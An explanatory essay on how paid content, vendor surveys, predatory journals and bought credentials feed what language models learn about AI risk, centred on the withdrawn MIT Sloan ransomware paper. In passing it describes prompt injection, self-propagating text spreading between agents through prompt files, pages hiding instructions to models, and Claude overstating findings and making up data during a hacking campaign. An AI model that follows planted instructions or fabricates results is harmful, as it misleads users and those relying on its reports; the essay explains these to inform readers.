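# Sponsored content and low-quality venues as inputs to what language models know about AI risk

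## What counts as sponsored content or a low-quality venue, and how does it reach a language model?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text, mostly from text that people have put on the web. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many also search the web while they answer. What they can tell someone about the risks of artificial intelligence therefore depends on what people have published about those risks, and people with something to sell published a good part of it. Security companies commission surveys about the threats their products address. Trade sites sell space in their news columns. Some journals will print nearly anything for a fee, and some authors care more about adding a publication to their CV than about being read.

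"AI risk" covers both attacks that use AI, such as phishing emails written with a model's help, and attacks on AI systems themselves. The best-known attack on AI systems is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and an AI agent (a model that can act, for instance by running code or sending messages) follows them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats the security of agents as separate from criminals using agents to attack others. AI risk also includes wider harms, up to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes.

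Companies sell remedies for both kinds of attack but have no comparable market for loss of control, so there is probably more paid text about attacks. But the two topics share vocabulary. SC Media's *AI agents shape up to be leading insider threat this year* (2026) relays a warning from an executive at Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, about agents that gain wide access without proper oversight. A model could easily draw on such text when a user asks about loss of control.

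### The kinds of material

Sponsored content is material that appears because someone with an interest in it paid, whether or not the payment is disclosed. The most obvious form is the labelled advertorial, an article that looks like journalism but carries a label such as "promoted". In its *ISB Media Kit*, Information Security Buzz offers guaranteed publication of sponsored posts for $250 each and says it runs them as promoted pieces. A vendor's essay on prompt injection published on those terms would be a labelled advertorial.

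A sponsored essay without a sponsor label is an unlabelled paid placement. The closest thing to a public rulebook for these is the *Advertising Deliverables Guidelines* of The Hacker News, a large cybersecurity news site. The site sells vendors an "Organic Article", which runs in the main news feed alongside regular articles. The vendor must write in the third person, may link to its own pages up to three times, and may not mention competitors. The guidelines specify the headline length and image size but no sponsor label, though individual articles may still carry one.

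The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, calls advertising that resembles the material around it "native advertising", and it requires a clear disclosure where readers would otherwise take the ad for independent work. In one of the FTC's examples, a shoe company pays a fitness magazine for an article on beautiful places to vacation. Because the article promotes no shoes, it is not an advertisement and need not be identifiable as one. By the same reasoning, if a security company paid for an alarming article about AI agents that left out its products, the article would be sponsored content but might not need an ad label.

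Affiliate content is reviews or comparisons that earn the publisher a commission when a reader buys, such as a list of the "best AI firewalls" with tracked links. Publishers also use similar content to sell leads, meaning contacts with likely buyers. In *Reach Cybersecurity Buyers Across Our Global Network*, TechnologyAdvice promises to generate leads for security vendors and advertises the product comparisons on its site eSecurityPlanet as a way to engage the people who decide on purchases.

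A press release is an announcement, usually of a product launch, that an organisation writes about itself for outlets to copy or condense. SecurityBrief's *The Ultimate Guide to AI Security* lists AvePoint's launch of an AI governance platform, along with the company's figure that 88.4% of organisations have already had at least one security incident related to AI agents. In a contributed column, an outsider writes under their own name on the outlet's site. Forbes Councils' *Share Your Insights And Expertise On Forbes.com* offers the organisation's members the chance to publish such columns, and promotes the articles as an "authoritative resource" to show clients. The founder of an AI security startup could use this to write about the threats that the startup counters.

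Vendor research is a study made or co-written by a company that sells a remedy for the problem studied. Heinemeyer (2024), writing for the security company Darktrace, reported a survey the company had commissioned, in which 89% of IT security teams expected AI-augmented threats to have a significant impact on their organisation within two years and 60% believed they were unprepared. These figures are opinions about the future, not counts of attacks. The categories also overlap, since AvePoint's 88.4% figure is vendor research that appeared alongside a product launch.

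Low-quality venues pose a different problem because they make claims look checked without checking them. A predatory journal charges publication fees but provides little or no real peer review. It might, for example, accept a paper on "deep learning against prompt injection" as soon as the fee clears. *Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey, 2019) presents a definition developed by 43 participants from ten countries, mainly with biomedicine in mind. Under this definition, predatory journals put self-interest ahead of scholarship, with signs such as misleading information and aggressive solicitation. The group deliberately left out the quality of peer review because outsiders currently have no way to assess it. Many legitimate journals are just as closed about their reviewing. A reader or a model therefore can't detect the most damaging defect, poor peer review, from the paper itself.

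An unreviewed preprint is a paper that its authors post before peer review, or instead of it. The Hacker News' *Agentic AI* (2026) page describes one from August 2026, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed that self-propagating text can spread between AI agents through the prompt files they keep between sessions. Preprints aren't presented as peer-reviewed, so preprint servers don't belong in the same category as predatory journals.

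AI security startups can also pay to enter or win awards, which give them a badge for their websites. The Hacker News' *Buy Nomination* page lists one entry at $699 and five at $2,499, and advises that more submissions bring "higher chances to win". It also says that independent judges choose the winners, so the money buys only entry. Cyber Defense Magazine's *Top InfoSec Innovators Awards for 2026* (2025) makes a similar pitch for entering several categories. Some sellers apparently skip the judging. Herring's *Sleazy Guy* recounts a cybersecurity expert's complaint about being offered an award for $1,200.

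### Who paid, who checked, and whether it is true

Sponsored content and text from low-quality venues vary in three separate ways: who paid for the text, whether anyone independent checked the work, and whether the claim is true.

Companies with a commercial interest in a claim are often right. The Hacker News (2026) covered a report by the company Oasis Security on a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, that let an attacker plant hidden instructions inside the model. Oasis gains when people worry about such flaws, but it reported this one to NVIDIA before publication, and its head of research says a later version fixed the problem on macOS and Linux. That claim also comes from Oasis, but anyone with the software could test it. Digitalisation World's *When AI hacks AI, the victims are still human* reads like an advertisement for the testing agent of a company called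 Ethiack, which found a way to take over accounts in the AI assistant OpenClaw. But the flaw has a severity score of 8.8 in the CVE register, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and OpenClaw's code is open for others to inspect.

Work that hasn't been peer reviewed can still be serious. Much research on AI safety appears only as preprints, company reports, or posts on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where other researchers debate it in the comments. A filter that required peer review would remove a large part of the field, but it would keep papers from predatory journals, because those journals claim to do peer review.

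Sponsored content can mislead even when it is accurate. The FTC considers a misleadingly formatted ad deceptive even if every product claim in it is true, because knowing that something is an ad affects how much weight people give it. *Advertising in AI systems* (Wu and Bao, 2025) makes a related point about models, that commercial content need not introduce falsehoods and may only make users familiar with the sponsor's products. I expect the same effect across the AI risk literature, where a hundred accurate vendor reports about flaws that products can fix would still give readers a lopsided picture of the risks.

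For some claims, it is easy to see who paid but hard to tell whether the claim is true. AvePoint's 88.4% figure depends on whom the company asked and what it counted as an incident. An agent with one unnecessary permission and an agent that leaked a customer database might both count.

Readers rarely have time to work through all this, so they rely on credibility signals, which are visible marks, such as a domain, title or citation, that people take as evidence of reliability. These signals are distinct from source reliability, which is how often a source's claims prove correct. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Cybercrime Magazine 2026 Media Kit* (2026) shows how a company can sell the signal. The publisher tells potential advertisers that few phrases are as popular among security people as "According to Cybersecurity Ventures". The phrase may well be that popular, but its popularity doesn't show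 how often the firm is right. University names work in the same way, as with a since-withdrawn paper on AI and ransomware from MIT's Sloan School of Management.

The Forbes name shows that a signal of quality can become detached from whatever earned it. The Columbia Journalism Review describes Forbes licensing its name to ventures including international editions, a book publisher and a property platform. *What Forbes Really Costs Around the World in 2026* (Storozhuk, 2026) lists prices for articles in the national editions, from $2,008 in Romania to $28,488 in the Middle East, and recommends the cheap ones as "budget proof-of-credibility". Storozhuk, whose byline includes the title "Official Member at Forbes Business Council", founded a company in this trade, so the list is itself marketing.

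### Two routes into a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer collects web pages, removes menus and formatting, and usually discards the web addresses. The training program then runs the text through the model in fragments, adjusting the model's internal numbers at each step so that it predicts the next fragment slightly better. The trained model retains the accumulated effect of many pages, including the advertorial, but no stored copies labeled with their sources. If fifty sites copied one press release, the model may have been trained on the claim fifty times with no sign that the copies shared an origin. Attributions are most likely to survive when they appear in the sentences themselves, which is one more reason to want a phrase like "According to Cybersecurity Ventures" in circulation.

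Retrieval means fetching pages when a user asks a question and adding them to the model's input. A retrieved claim normally comes with a title and an address. The answer can cite the page, the model can compare it with others, and the user can open it, but the name of whoever paid may not appear anywhere on it. A new page can affect answers as soon as a search finds it, and stops affecting them when it disappears. In pretraining, by contrast, a page is taken in only when a developer trains a new model, and deleting the page later doesn't change models that already learned from it.

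Retrieval doesn't always happen. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, describes one test in which ChatGPT answered without searching in 57.8% of runs. The queries were a small Swiss set, so the figure won't carry over everywhere. Martinez breaks the chance that an answer cites a given page into three factors:

chance of citation = (chance that the system searches) × (chance that the search finds the page) × (chance that the answer cites the page once found)

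If the system searches 42.2% of the time, as in that test, finds a certain sponsored article in half of those searches, and cites it half the time it finds it, the article will be cited in about 10.6% of answers. When the system doesn't search, it answers from what the model learned in training, so that older route still matters a good deal.

Advertisers can also pay the AI company directly. Wu and Bao imagine a platform that takes an advertiser's money and adds the advertiser's text to the material the model uses to compose its answer. That platform knows which text is sponsored and can tag it, whereas one that merely retrieves a sponsored web article may not know that it is sponsored. Wu and Bao also warn that if developers reuse answers that contained ads, along with users' reactions to them, in later training, the commercial slant can persist after the record of sponsorship is gone.

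### Generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of publishing or editing web content so that AI systems cite or repeat it, much as companies have long edited pages to climb search rankings. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues named the practice in *GEO* (2023). They took the top five Google results for each of 10,000 queries on general subjects, picked one of the five pages at random, and had a language model rewrite it in each of nine ways, such as using a more authoritative tone or adding statistics or quotations. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, then answered the query from the five pages. They measured how much of the answer drew on the rewritten page, giving more weight to words near the top.

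Added quotations worked best, raising the page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%. This relative gain of about 41% is the source of the "up to 40%" that GEO sellers often repeat. As Martinez points out, the page was already among the five that the model received. The experiment did not test whether a search would have found the page or whether anyone would have clicked on it. It also did not strictly require the added statistics to be true.

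Later tests of the recipes have had less favorable results. In one that Martinez reviews, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant gain. In another, which included the search step, rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and cut its final citations by 6%. None of this work concerned AI risk.

Besides rewriting content, an advertiser can publish more of it. In a March 2026 case about shopping, a consumer-rights programme on Chinese state television exposed organisations that had mass-produced sponsored articles, fabricated product reviews and invented expert credentials to feed chatbots. In an account on the website of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, the researcher Yao Jinxin said the method works by "contaminating the materials" an AI consults, rather than by rewriting its brain.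 Sellers of placements have noticed the demand. Storozhuk prices a Forbes Council membership at $5,039 and describes its "LLM-Friendly badge" (LLM stands for large language model) as useful for citations in AI answers.

Paid text used to reach human readers and the ranking software of search engines. It now also reaches language models, which restate it in their own words. An advertorial that hardly anyone read when it was published can supply part of an answer months later, and the answer may omit the "promoted" label. Martinez lists this among the risks of generative engine optimization (GEO): sponsored material can influence an answer without the disclosure that conventional advertising requires. GEO can also be honest, and a safety researcher who states a finding clearly near the top of a page is doing a version of it. Martinez would separate acceptable from deceptive GEO by asking whether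 the edit keeps the facts intact, whether the evidence is verifiable, whether the page hides instructions to the model, and whether it discloses its commercial purpose.

### Repeating a claim and trusting its source

Suppose a chatbot repeats AvePoint's figure that 88.4% of organisations have had a security incident involving AI agents. The figure may have appeared many times in the model's training data, or it may be on the only page its search returned. In either case, the repetition alone is not evidence that the model gives AvePoint more weight than other sources. Chatbots have also described an eye disease that a researcher made up, and they could have done so without giving its source any special weight.

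Treating a source as an authority is a separate behaviour and needs its own test. The experimenter attributes the same claim to Forbes in one version and to an unknown blog in another. If the model is more confident in the Forbes version, the name is affecting its confidence. Whether the name should have this effect depends on source discernment, which means changing one's belief more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. A model that has merely picked up AvePoint's number may drop it when a better survey comes along, but one that defers to the Forbes name will tend to accept the next claim under that name as well, including one that somebody placed in the Romanian edition for $2,008.

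## How does paid content shape what is written about AI security?

The ransomware paper that MIT's business school withdrew is an unusually well-documented case of a security company's claim becoming common knowledge. Ransomware is software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues said in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors belonged to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at the school. The other two worked for Safe Security, which sells software for estimating cyber risk, and one of them, Vidit Baxi, had co-founded the company. The title page gives all four affiliations, so readers of the paper could see that a vendor had co-written it.

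### How an incident came to count as AI-driven

The exact figure is 80.83%, or 2,272 incidents out of 2,811. The authors listed 29 hacking groups that they said used AI, from state-backed spies to ransomware gangs. They then counted every incident recorded under the names of eight of the gangs. The paper does not describe checking any of the incidents for signs of AI. If one member of the LockBit gang had once asked a chatbot to tidy up an email, this method would count all 815 of LockBit's attacks.

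The paper also doesn't explain how the authors decided that a gang used AI. For four of the eight gangs, the footnotes in the table of AI-enabled groups lead to general overviews by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The footnote for Akira leads to a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a forecast for the year after the attacks in question. Only the footnote for FunkSec cites a page whose title calls the gang itself AI-powered, though it says "alleged". FunkSec accounted for 74 incidents, or 2.6% of the total, which gives some idea of how much of the 80.83% had a relevant source behind it but isn't an estimate of the true share.

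The total has problems too. The paper first gives 2,811 as the number of ransomware incidents recorded in 2023 and 2024. But in a later table of ten "AI associated" gangs, the incidents for 2024 alone add up to 2,811.

| Gang | Incidents in 2024 | Among the eight counted as AI-enabled? |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
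| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| FunkSec | 74 | Yes |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 counted |

The headline number appears to be eight gangs' share of the total for ten gangs in a single year, with every other gang in the world left out of the denominator. It also conflicts with the table's heading, which describes all ten gangs as associated with AI and would make the share 100%. According to a chart caption elsewhere in the paper, the top ten gangs account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks, which is a different claim and doesn't fit with a total made up of those same ten.

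The wording also changed within the paper, before any journalist was involved. In the body, 80.83% of incidents "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". In the executive summary, AI "drives" 80% of attacks, and in the subtitle they are "AI-Driven". This turns a statement about who carried out the attacks into a claim about how they were carried out, which the authors had no data on.

### How the number spread

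The claim first circulated within MIT. According to *AI and Cybersecurity*, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's summary of its members-only conference in May 2025, the group's co-director Stuart Madnick told the audience that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven. Michael Siegel, the paper's first author, moderated a panel that day that included Baxi.

MIT Sloan then promoted the paper in an article on its own site, and Techzine traces the wider media coverage to that article. By September the trade press was reporting the story. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* said that AI tools now "powered" 80% of attacks and that the share would probably rise. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI* on the trade site SecureWorld, assured readers that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and came from comprehensive real-world data. Dataconomy (2025) repeated the paper's recommended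 defences the same day. Mugglehead emphasised MIT's standing, calling it "the top-ranking school".

In one list, the paper swaps the figures for ALPHV and BlackBasta. It gives ALPHV 189 incidents, as Sivesind's article does, but the paper's text and later table give 155. The error is small, but anyone comparing two pages of the paper would have noticed it, which shows how little checking was done.

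Other sites repeated these secondhand reports. Rosenquist (2025) wrote in a short blog post, *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, that adversaries had used AI "80.8% of the time". The Security Bloggers Network syndicated the post to Security Boulevard, CISO Platform ran the same text, and another copy appeared under the same title on the blogging site Steemit. Red Sky Alliance's *AI & Ransomware Together* lightly reworded the SecureWorld article and ended with contact details for the company's threat-intelligence service. To a reader or a model in training, these posts look like agreement across the field, but they all trace back to a single division calculation.

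### The criticism and the withdrawal

Later in 2025, two well-known security researchers publicly criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont wrote that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that the description was untrue of many groups he monitored. Marcus Hutchins objected that "used AI" seemed to mean any use at all, and that the authors never explained how they knew which groups used it. He also said that several of the groups had stopped operating before 2023, one of them before the first GPT model came out.

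The objection about the definition directly undermines the 80.83% figure. The objection about defunct groups concerns the paper's examples of what AI-powered malware can do, which include Maze, Conti and Emotet. The paper even calls WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks from 2017, AI-powered. None of these names is among the eight gangs in the count, so removing them would not change the figure, but they are good evidence that nobody who knew the field had reviewed the text.

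Beaumont went further, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. He wrote that companies that respond to break-ins find the usual causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing." He does this work himself, so his testimony is informed. But it mostly concerns how attackers get in, and they could still use AI for other tasks, such as drafting ransom notes. Neither critic published a count of his own, and the true share for 2024 remains unknown.

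MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note saying that it was being updated after "some recent reviews". In a reply quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Siegel said the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. The second point implies that there was not yet a way to measure AI use in these attacks, which undermines the paper's 80.83% figure and its claim to be grounded in "hard data".

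Techzine reports that Safe Security was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. The board claim is imprecise, since Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* page lists Siegel as an adviser, not a director. The page is undated, so it doesn't establish that he held the role when the paper came out, and it doesn't mention pay. The paper contains no statement about funding or conflicts of interest. Readers could see that two of its authors worked for Safe Security, but not that Siegel, the first author, had advised the company at some point.

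The company's interest also shows in the paper's recommendations, one of which is that executives adopt automated, AI-driven "risk quantification". Safe Security sells risk quantification, and the footnote cites the company's blog post about its own product. A Safe Security press release, *Business operations and technology leader Suja Chandrasekaran joins SAFE's Board of Advisors*, describes the product in the same terms and says its algorithms were "co-developed with MIT".

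### What stayed online

The corrections appeared in fewer places than the claim had. Pixel Envy points out that the same TechRadar reporter wrote both the first story and the one about the withdrawal. The second says that "several outlets" had cited the paper without mentioning that TechRadar was one of them, and the first had received no update or link. Archived copies of the SecureWorld article and of Rosenquist's post on Security Boulevard have no correction either, though the pages may have changed since they were archived. Rosenquist's post still links to the PDF that MIT deleted.

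MIT Sloan revised its own article, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* (Church). According to an editor's note, the article no longer refers to a working paper that is "being updated following recent reviews". The note doesn't mention the 80% figure or what was wrong with it. The article still contains the paper's three-part defence plan, including automated risk analysis. A model trained on this page would learn the paper's advice under MIT's name, without the statistic that had made the advice sound urgent.

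The dispute over the 80% figure also produced plenty of text, and some of it quickly reached an AI system. TechRadar reports that Google's AI search assistant called the figure "not supported by current data". This was a single answer, given after critics had published material that a search could find. A system searching for the same statistic in September would have found mainly repetitions of the claim.

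### Why vendors produce numbers like this

All of this could have happened without anyone lying. A vendor benefits when people hear a large number about a problem it can address. A university group that depends on paying members benefits from being topical, and a trade reporter gets a statistic and a professor to quote with little work. Any of them could have checked the number in a few hours, but doing so would probably have ruined the story. The people who did check it had no stake in the paper and did so about half a year late.

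In *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley examined surveys that estimate what cybercrime costs. Most respondents in such surveys have lost nothing, and a few report large losses that nobody verifies. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, that answer alone adds $50 to the average loss per person and $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. Florêncio and Herley found that in many surveys a handful of such answers made up most of the total. Both worked at Microsoft, which also sells security products, so an industry affiliation doesn't determine which way a paper will lean.

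Surveys about AI attacks usually ask yes-or-no questions, so one extreme answer can't skew the result in the same way, but respondents still may not know the answer. Palmer (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*, reports a survey by the security company Proofpoint in which 65% of organisations hit by ransomware said that AI had made the attack more effective. Many respondents said that the first message had looked genuine. But recipients can't tell from a well-written phishing email who or what wrote it, and people who have read for two years that criminals use chatbots will tend to assume that a chatbot did. Proofpoint advised organisations to stop attacks "at the point of entry" and protect identities, which is largely what it sells. The finding may still be right. Palmer's headline does attribute the claim to the victims, and Proofpoint's own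 strategy chief said in the same article that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware".

Selective reporting is harder to spot than a bad survey, since every published item can be true. *A Tale of Two Cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) compared a decade of public threat reports from security companies with those from independent research centres. The companies wrote mainly about sophisticated attacks on prominent victims and neglected attacks on activists, journalists and other parts of civil society, who can't afford expensive protection. The paper concluded that such reports serve as advertising as much as intelligence. Its data predate today's AI models, but the incentive remains. A company that guards corporate AI agents has good reason to publish on hijacked corporate agents, and no obvious reason to study voice-cloning fraud against pensioners or a model that resists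 correction.

Some vendor reports are still useful, because security companies see attacks that nobody else sees. Beaumont pointed to the records of commercial incident-response firms as evidence against the MIT paper. Those records describe what investigators found on particular machines, whereas the 80.83% figure was based on gangs' reputations and Proofpoint's 65% on victims' impressions. A reader can make that distinction without knowing who paid.

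The distinction matters because new figures keep appearing. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) appeared in October. Its figure and the 80% from the year before show a trend only if they count the same thing, and "linked" could cover anything from a gang that once used a translation tool to an attack that an agent ran from start to finish. A reader or a model that compares the two percentages may still see a slow rise.

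### AI developers as interested sources

AI companies have an interest in what people believe about AI attacks. An alarming report about a model also makes the model look capable. Developers can use it to justify restricting access or to argue for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. A reassuring report protects sales and keeps regulators away. Because these interests conflict, readers who know that a claim comes from a developer still can't tell whether to adjust it up or down. Outsiders also mostly can't inspect developers' records of how people misuse their models.

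Infosecurity Magazine's *Why 'AI-Powered' Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, an opinion piece, cited a report by Anthropic alongside the MIT paper as a second case of possible exaggeration. Anthropic said that state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code tool against around 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases, with humans doing only 10–20% of the work. Critics objected that the report gave no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as addresses of attacking machines) that let other defenders look for the same intruder. The objection is fair because the omission makes the claim harder to check, but it is a weaker reason to think the claim false. The comparison with MIT is also somewhat unfair, because Anthropic described a campaign it said it had observed on its own service, whereas the MIT paper inferred AI use from the names of gangs. Anthropic also admitted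 that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data during the attacks, which would not help promote the product.

An outside check on a developer's claim is more useful than guesses about its motive. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on the grounds that its hacking ability had advanced sharply. Sceptics could reasonably ask whether this was caution or marketing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic's claim was therefore partly right, and anyone who dismissed it because of its source would have missed the jump in exploitation.

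Later events have made the opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine out of date. On 3 November 2026 the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps British organisations deal with cyberattacks, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said they were exploiting the same kinds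 of weakness as before, but faster, at lower cost and more persistently. By December the NCSC had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The rise that began in September 2026 doesn't vindicate the MIT paper, which made a claim about 2024 without evidence for it. But a model that learned from the 2025 debunkings that AI-assisted attacks are mostly hype would now be badly wrong. The NCSC's statement gives no percentage, which makes it less quotable than the 80.83% figure, but it is probably more useful to someone deciding how quickly to patch their servers.

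### Paid campaigns about AI risk

Vendors and developers mostly pay for claims about particular threats. Groups on both sides of the debate also pay to influence public opinion about AI risk in general. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a US political funding network backed by more than $100 million that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its advocacy arm, Build American AI, later announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI policy in place of separate state laws. Among groups that worry about catastrophic risk, the Future of Life Institute funds people who make videos, podcasts and newsletters about AI through its Digital Media Accelerator. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has sponsored videos by YouTube creators.

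All of this is sponsored content, though many of the funders and creators presumably believe its claims. A video sponsored by a safety group deserves the same scrutiny as an advertisement bought by an industry group.

The sponsor named on paid content isn't always the original source of the money. In the United States, political committees must report their donors to the election regulator, but non-profit advocacy groups generally don't have to name theirs publicly. Viewers of an advertisement can therefore see a sponsor's name and still learn very little about who funded it. The creator of a sponsored video may name the group on screen or in the description, and YouTube has its own label for paid promotion. Either notice is easy to lose when someone transcribes the video or when a blogger who found it persuasive repeats the argument.

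## How do predatory journals and bought credentials create apparent experts?

The vendors and campaign groups that pay for text about AI mostly want to persuade readers, whereas an author who pays a predatory journal usually wants a publication to list on a CV or submit with a visa application. The author may not mind if nobody reads the paper, but it still goes online and links their name to a subject.

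### How the journals make money

Open-access journals normally charge authors a publication fee to cover their costs, because their papers are free to read. The fee can be steep. According to Retraction Watch's *‘The exploitation still remains’*, associate editors of one statistics journal resigned over a $3,000 charge. A predatory journal collects the same kind of fee but skips the expensive work of finding experts to read each paper and rejecting the bad ones. Each rejection would also lose it a fee. Its papers are free to read, so web crawlers can collect them easily, while much of what better journals publish is behind a paywall.

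In *Predatory publication of AI-generated research papers*, Burgiss, Tatum and colleagues (2024) tested how little it takes to get into such journals. The team, at Virginia Tech's National Security Institute, started from a public blacklist of 1,298 suspect publishers and journals and kept those that covered computing, engineering and related subjects. They had ChatGPT write five short papers, on topics such as prompt engineering, fraud detection and sorting algorithms, and submitted them 256 times under invented names. They designed the papers to fool a novice but not anyone with a bachelor's degree in the field. The papers rambled, reported impossibly good results and cited only works that did not exist.

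Of the 256 journals, 115 never replied, 55 accepted the paper, 10 rejected it, and 76 replied without giving a decision. (The breakdown by email and web form adds up to 58 acceptances, so the total may be slightly off.) The 55 acceptances are 21% of all submissions but 85% of all decisions. Neither figure is quite an acceptance rate, because the team never answered the journals' emails. Sixty-one journals had asked for some further step besides payment. Some would probably have accepted the paper if the team had complied, and others may have been starting a real review.

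Forty-two journals asked for money straight away, whether or not they had accepted the paper, with fees from $30 to $2,599. Journals that had accepted the paper and named a price asked for $618 on average. When no payment came, several offered discounts of 40% to 94%. Three journals reported plagiarism scans that found only 2–3% overlap with existing text, as expected for papers newly written by ChatGPT. Looking up a single reference would have exposed any of the five papers. The ten rejections are evidence that at least some blacklisted journals read their submissions.

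The team also compared the office addresses and staff listed on the journals' websites, and found that supposedly separate companies shared both. One director moved between several journals, and one recurring address appeared to be a home. Some of these connections led to OMICS, a publisher against which the FTC had won a $50.1 million judgment, and four of the journals that accepted a fake paper had links to it. So four journals that publish the same claim may all belong to one business.

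For ethical reasons, Burgiss and colleagues sent nothing to reputable journals, so their test can't show how much worse the suspect ones are. It does show that fake papers can stay online. One journal published the sorting paper without asking for a fee or contacting its made-up author again. In a similar case in late 2025, Pascual Diago, a professor of mathematics education, sent an obstetrics journal a ChatGPT-generated paper on how maths teaching affects childbirth. In The Scientist's *Pregnancy Cravings for Prime Numbers?*, Diago recounts how the journal accepted the paper, billed him $2,949 and published it even though he never paid. The paper has a DOI, the permanent identifier that scholarly databases use.

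During the six months of the Virginia Tech experiment, 38 domains on the blacklist stopped hosting a publisher. At about 11 of them, a user trying to check a paper would find a gambling site.

### A visa with a checklist

Some people buy publications to help them qualify for the EB-1A, a US visa category for people of "extraordinary ability" that the press calls the "Einstein visa". Applicants must meet at least three of ten criteria. Officials then separately judge the whole record, a step the National Law Review describes as a final merits determination. The policy manual of USCIS (2025), the immigration agency, gives the standard as "sustained national or international acclaim".

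Melissa Warburton, an immigration lawyer who used to work at USCIS, told CBS News that the vast majority of EB-1A applicants are not fraudulent (*Demand for high-achiever visas fuels a pay-to-play industry for scientific research*). Many are in a difficult position because US law caps employment visas at 7% per country, whatever the country's population, so skilled Indians can wait years in other categories. EB-1A petitions roughly tripled, from about 2,500 in the last quarter of 2021 to nearly 7,500 in the second quarter of 2025.

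The criteria are specific enough to work as a shopping list. CBS News found dozens of advertisements on Telegram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and in ThePrint's *Indians are gaming US immigration to get Einstein visas* an immigration lawyer, Rahul Reddy, describes ringing up agents while posing as a client. Most of the criteria that matter to a technologist had a seller:

| Criterion | What sellers offered | Reported price |
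|---|---|---|
| Prizes and awards | An award the buyer would "definitely" get | About $800 (ThePrint) |
| Scholarly articles | A place as fourth author on a computer science paper | $500 (CBS News) |
| Original contributions | A new article that cites the buyer's work | $500 (CBS News) |
| Judging others' work | A seat on the jury of an award | No separate price; full service from $10,000 to $30,000 (ThePrint) |
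| Press coverage of the applicant | Articles in niche trade magazines | None given (ThePrint) |

Visa applicants use citations to show that their work had influence, although citations aren't a criterion. The citation seller, based in Nigeria, said he had a team of ten writing articles that would cite the client's papers. The price list for Forbes' national editions gives some idea of what press coverage costs, though nothing ties the seller of that coverage to visas.

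Abhishek Bakare, a software engineer who had built a tool to spot low-quality research, pretended to be interested in buying a $500 author slot on a paper and recorded the call. The seller told him, "I'm adding you literally at the very last stage." The seller later denied selling authorship and said the $500 was a conference fee. A conference co-sponsored by the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, had accepted a paper with the same title, so blacklisting weak journals would not have caught this one.

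Besides visa applicants, the customers include foreign doctors who want hospital training posts in the United States. *A new breed of paper mill targeting international medical graduates* (Richardson, 2024) describes firms that sell them guaranteed publications. Retraction Watch reports that prices for a first-author slot range from $56 to $5,600 in BuyTheBy, a dataset compiled from thousands of advertisements.

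USCIS told CBS News that it was screening thoroughly and that anyone who submitted fake evidence would "face the consequences", which can include losing the visa or being barred from the country. It also announced a new vetting centre, but nobody outside the agency knows how much of that effort will go to the EB-1A, which makes up less than 1% of its applications. The approval rate for petitions had already fallen to about 67% by mid-2025. A planned rule that would have clarified what evidence counts has since been withdrawn, according to Manifest Law's *DHS Plans Major Employment Based Green Card Reforms for 2026*.

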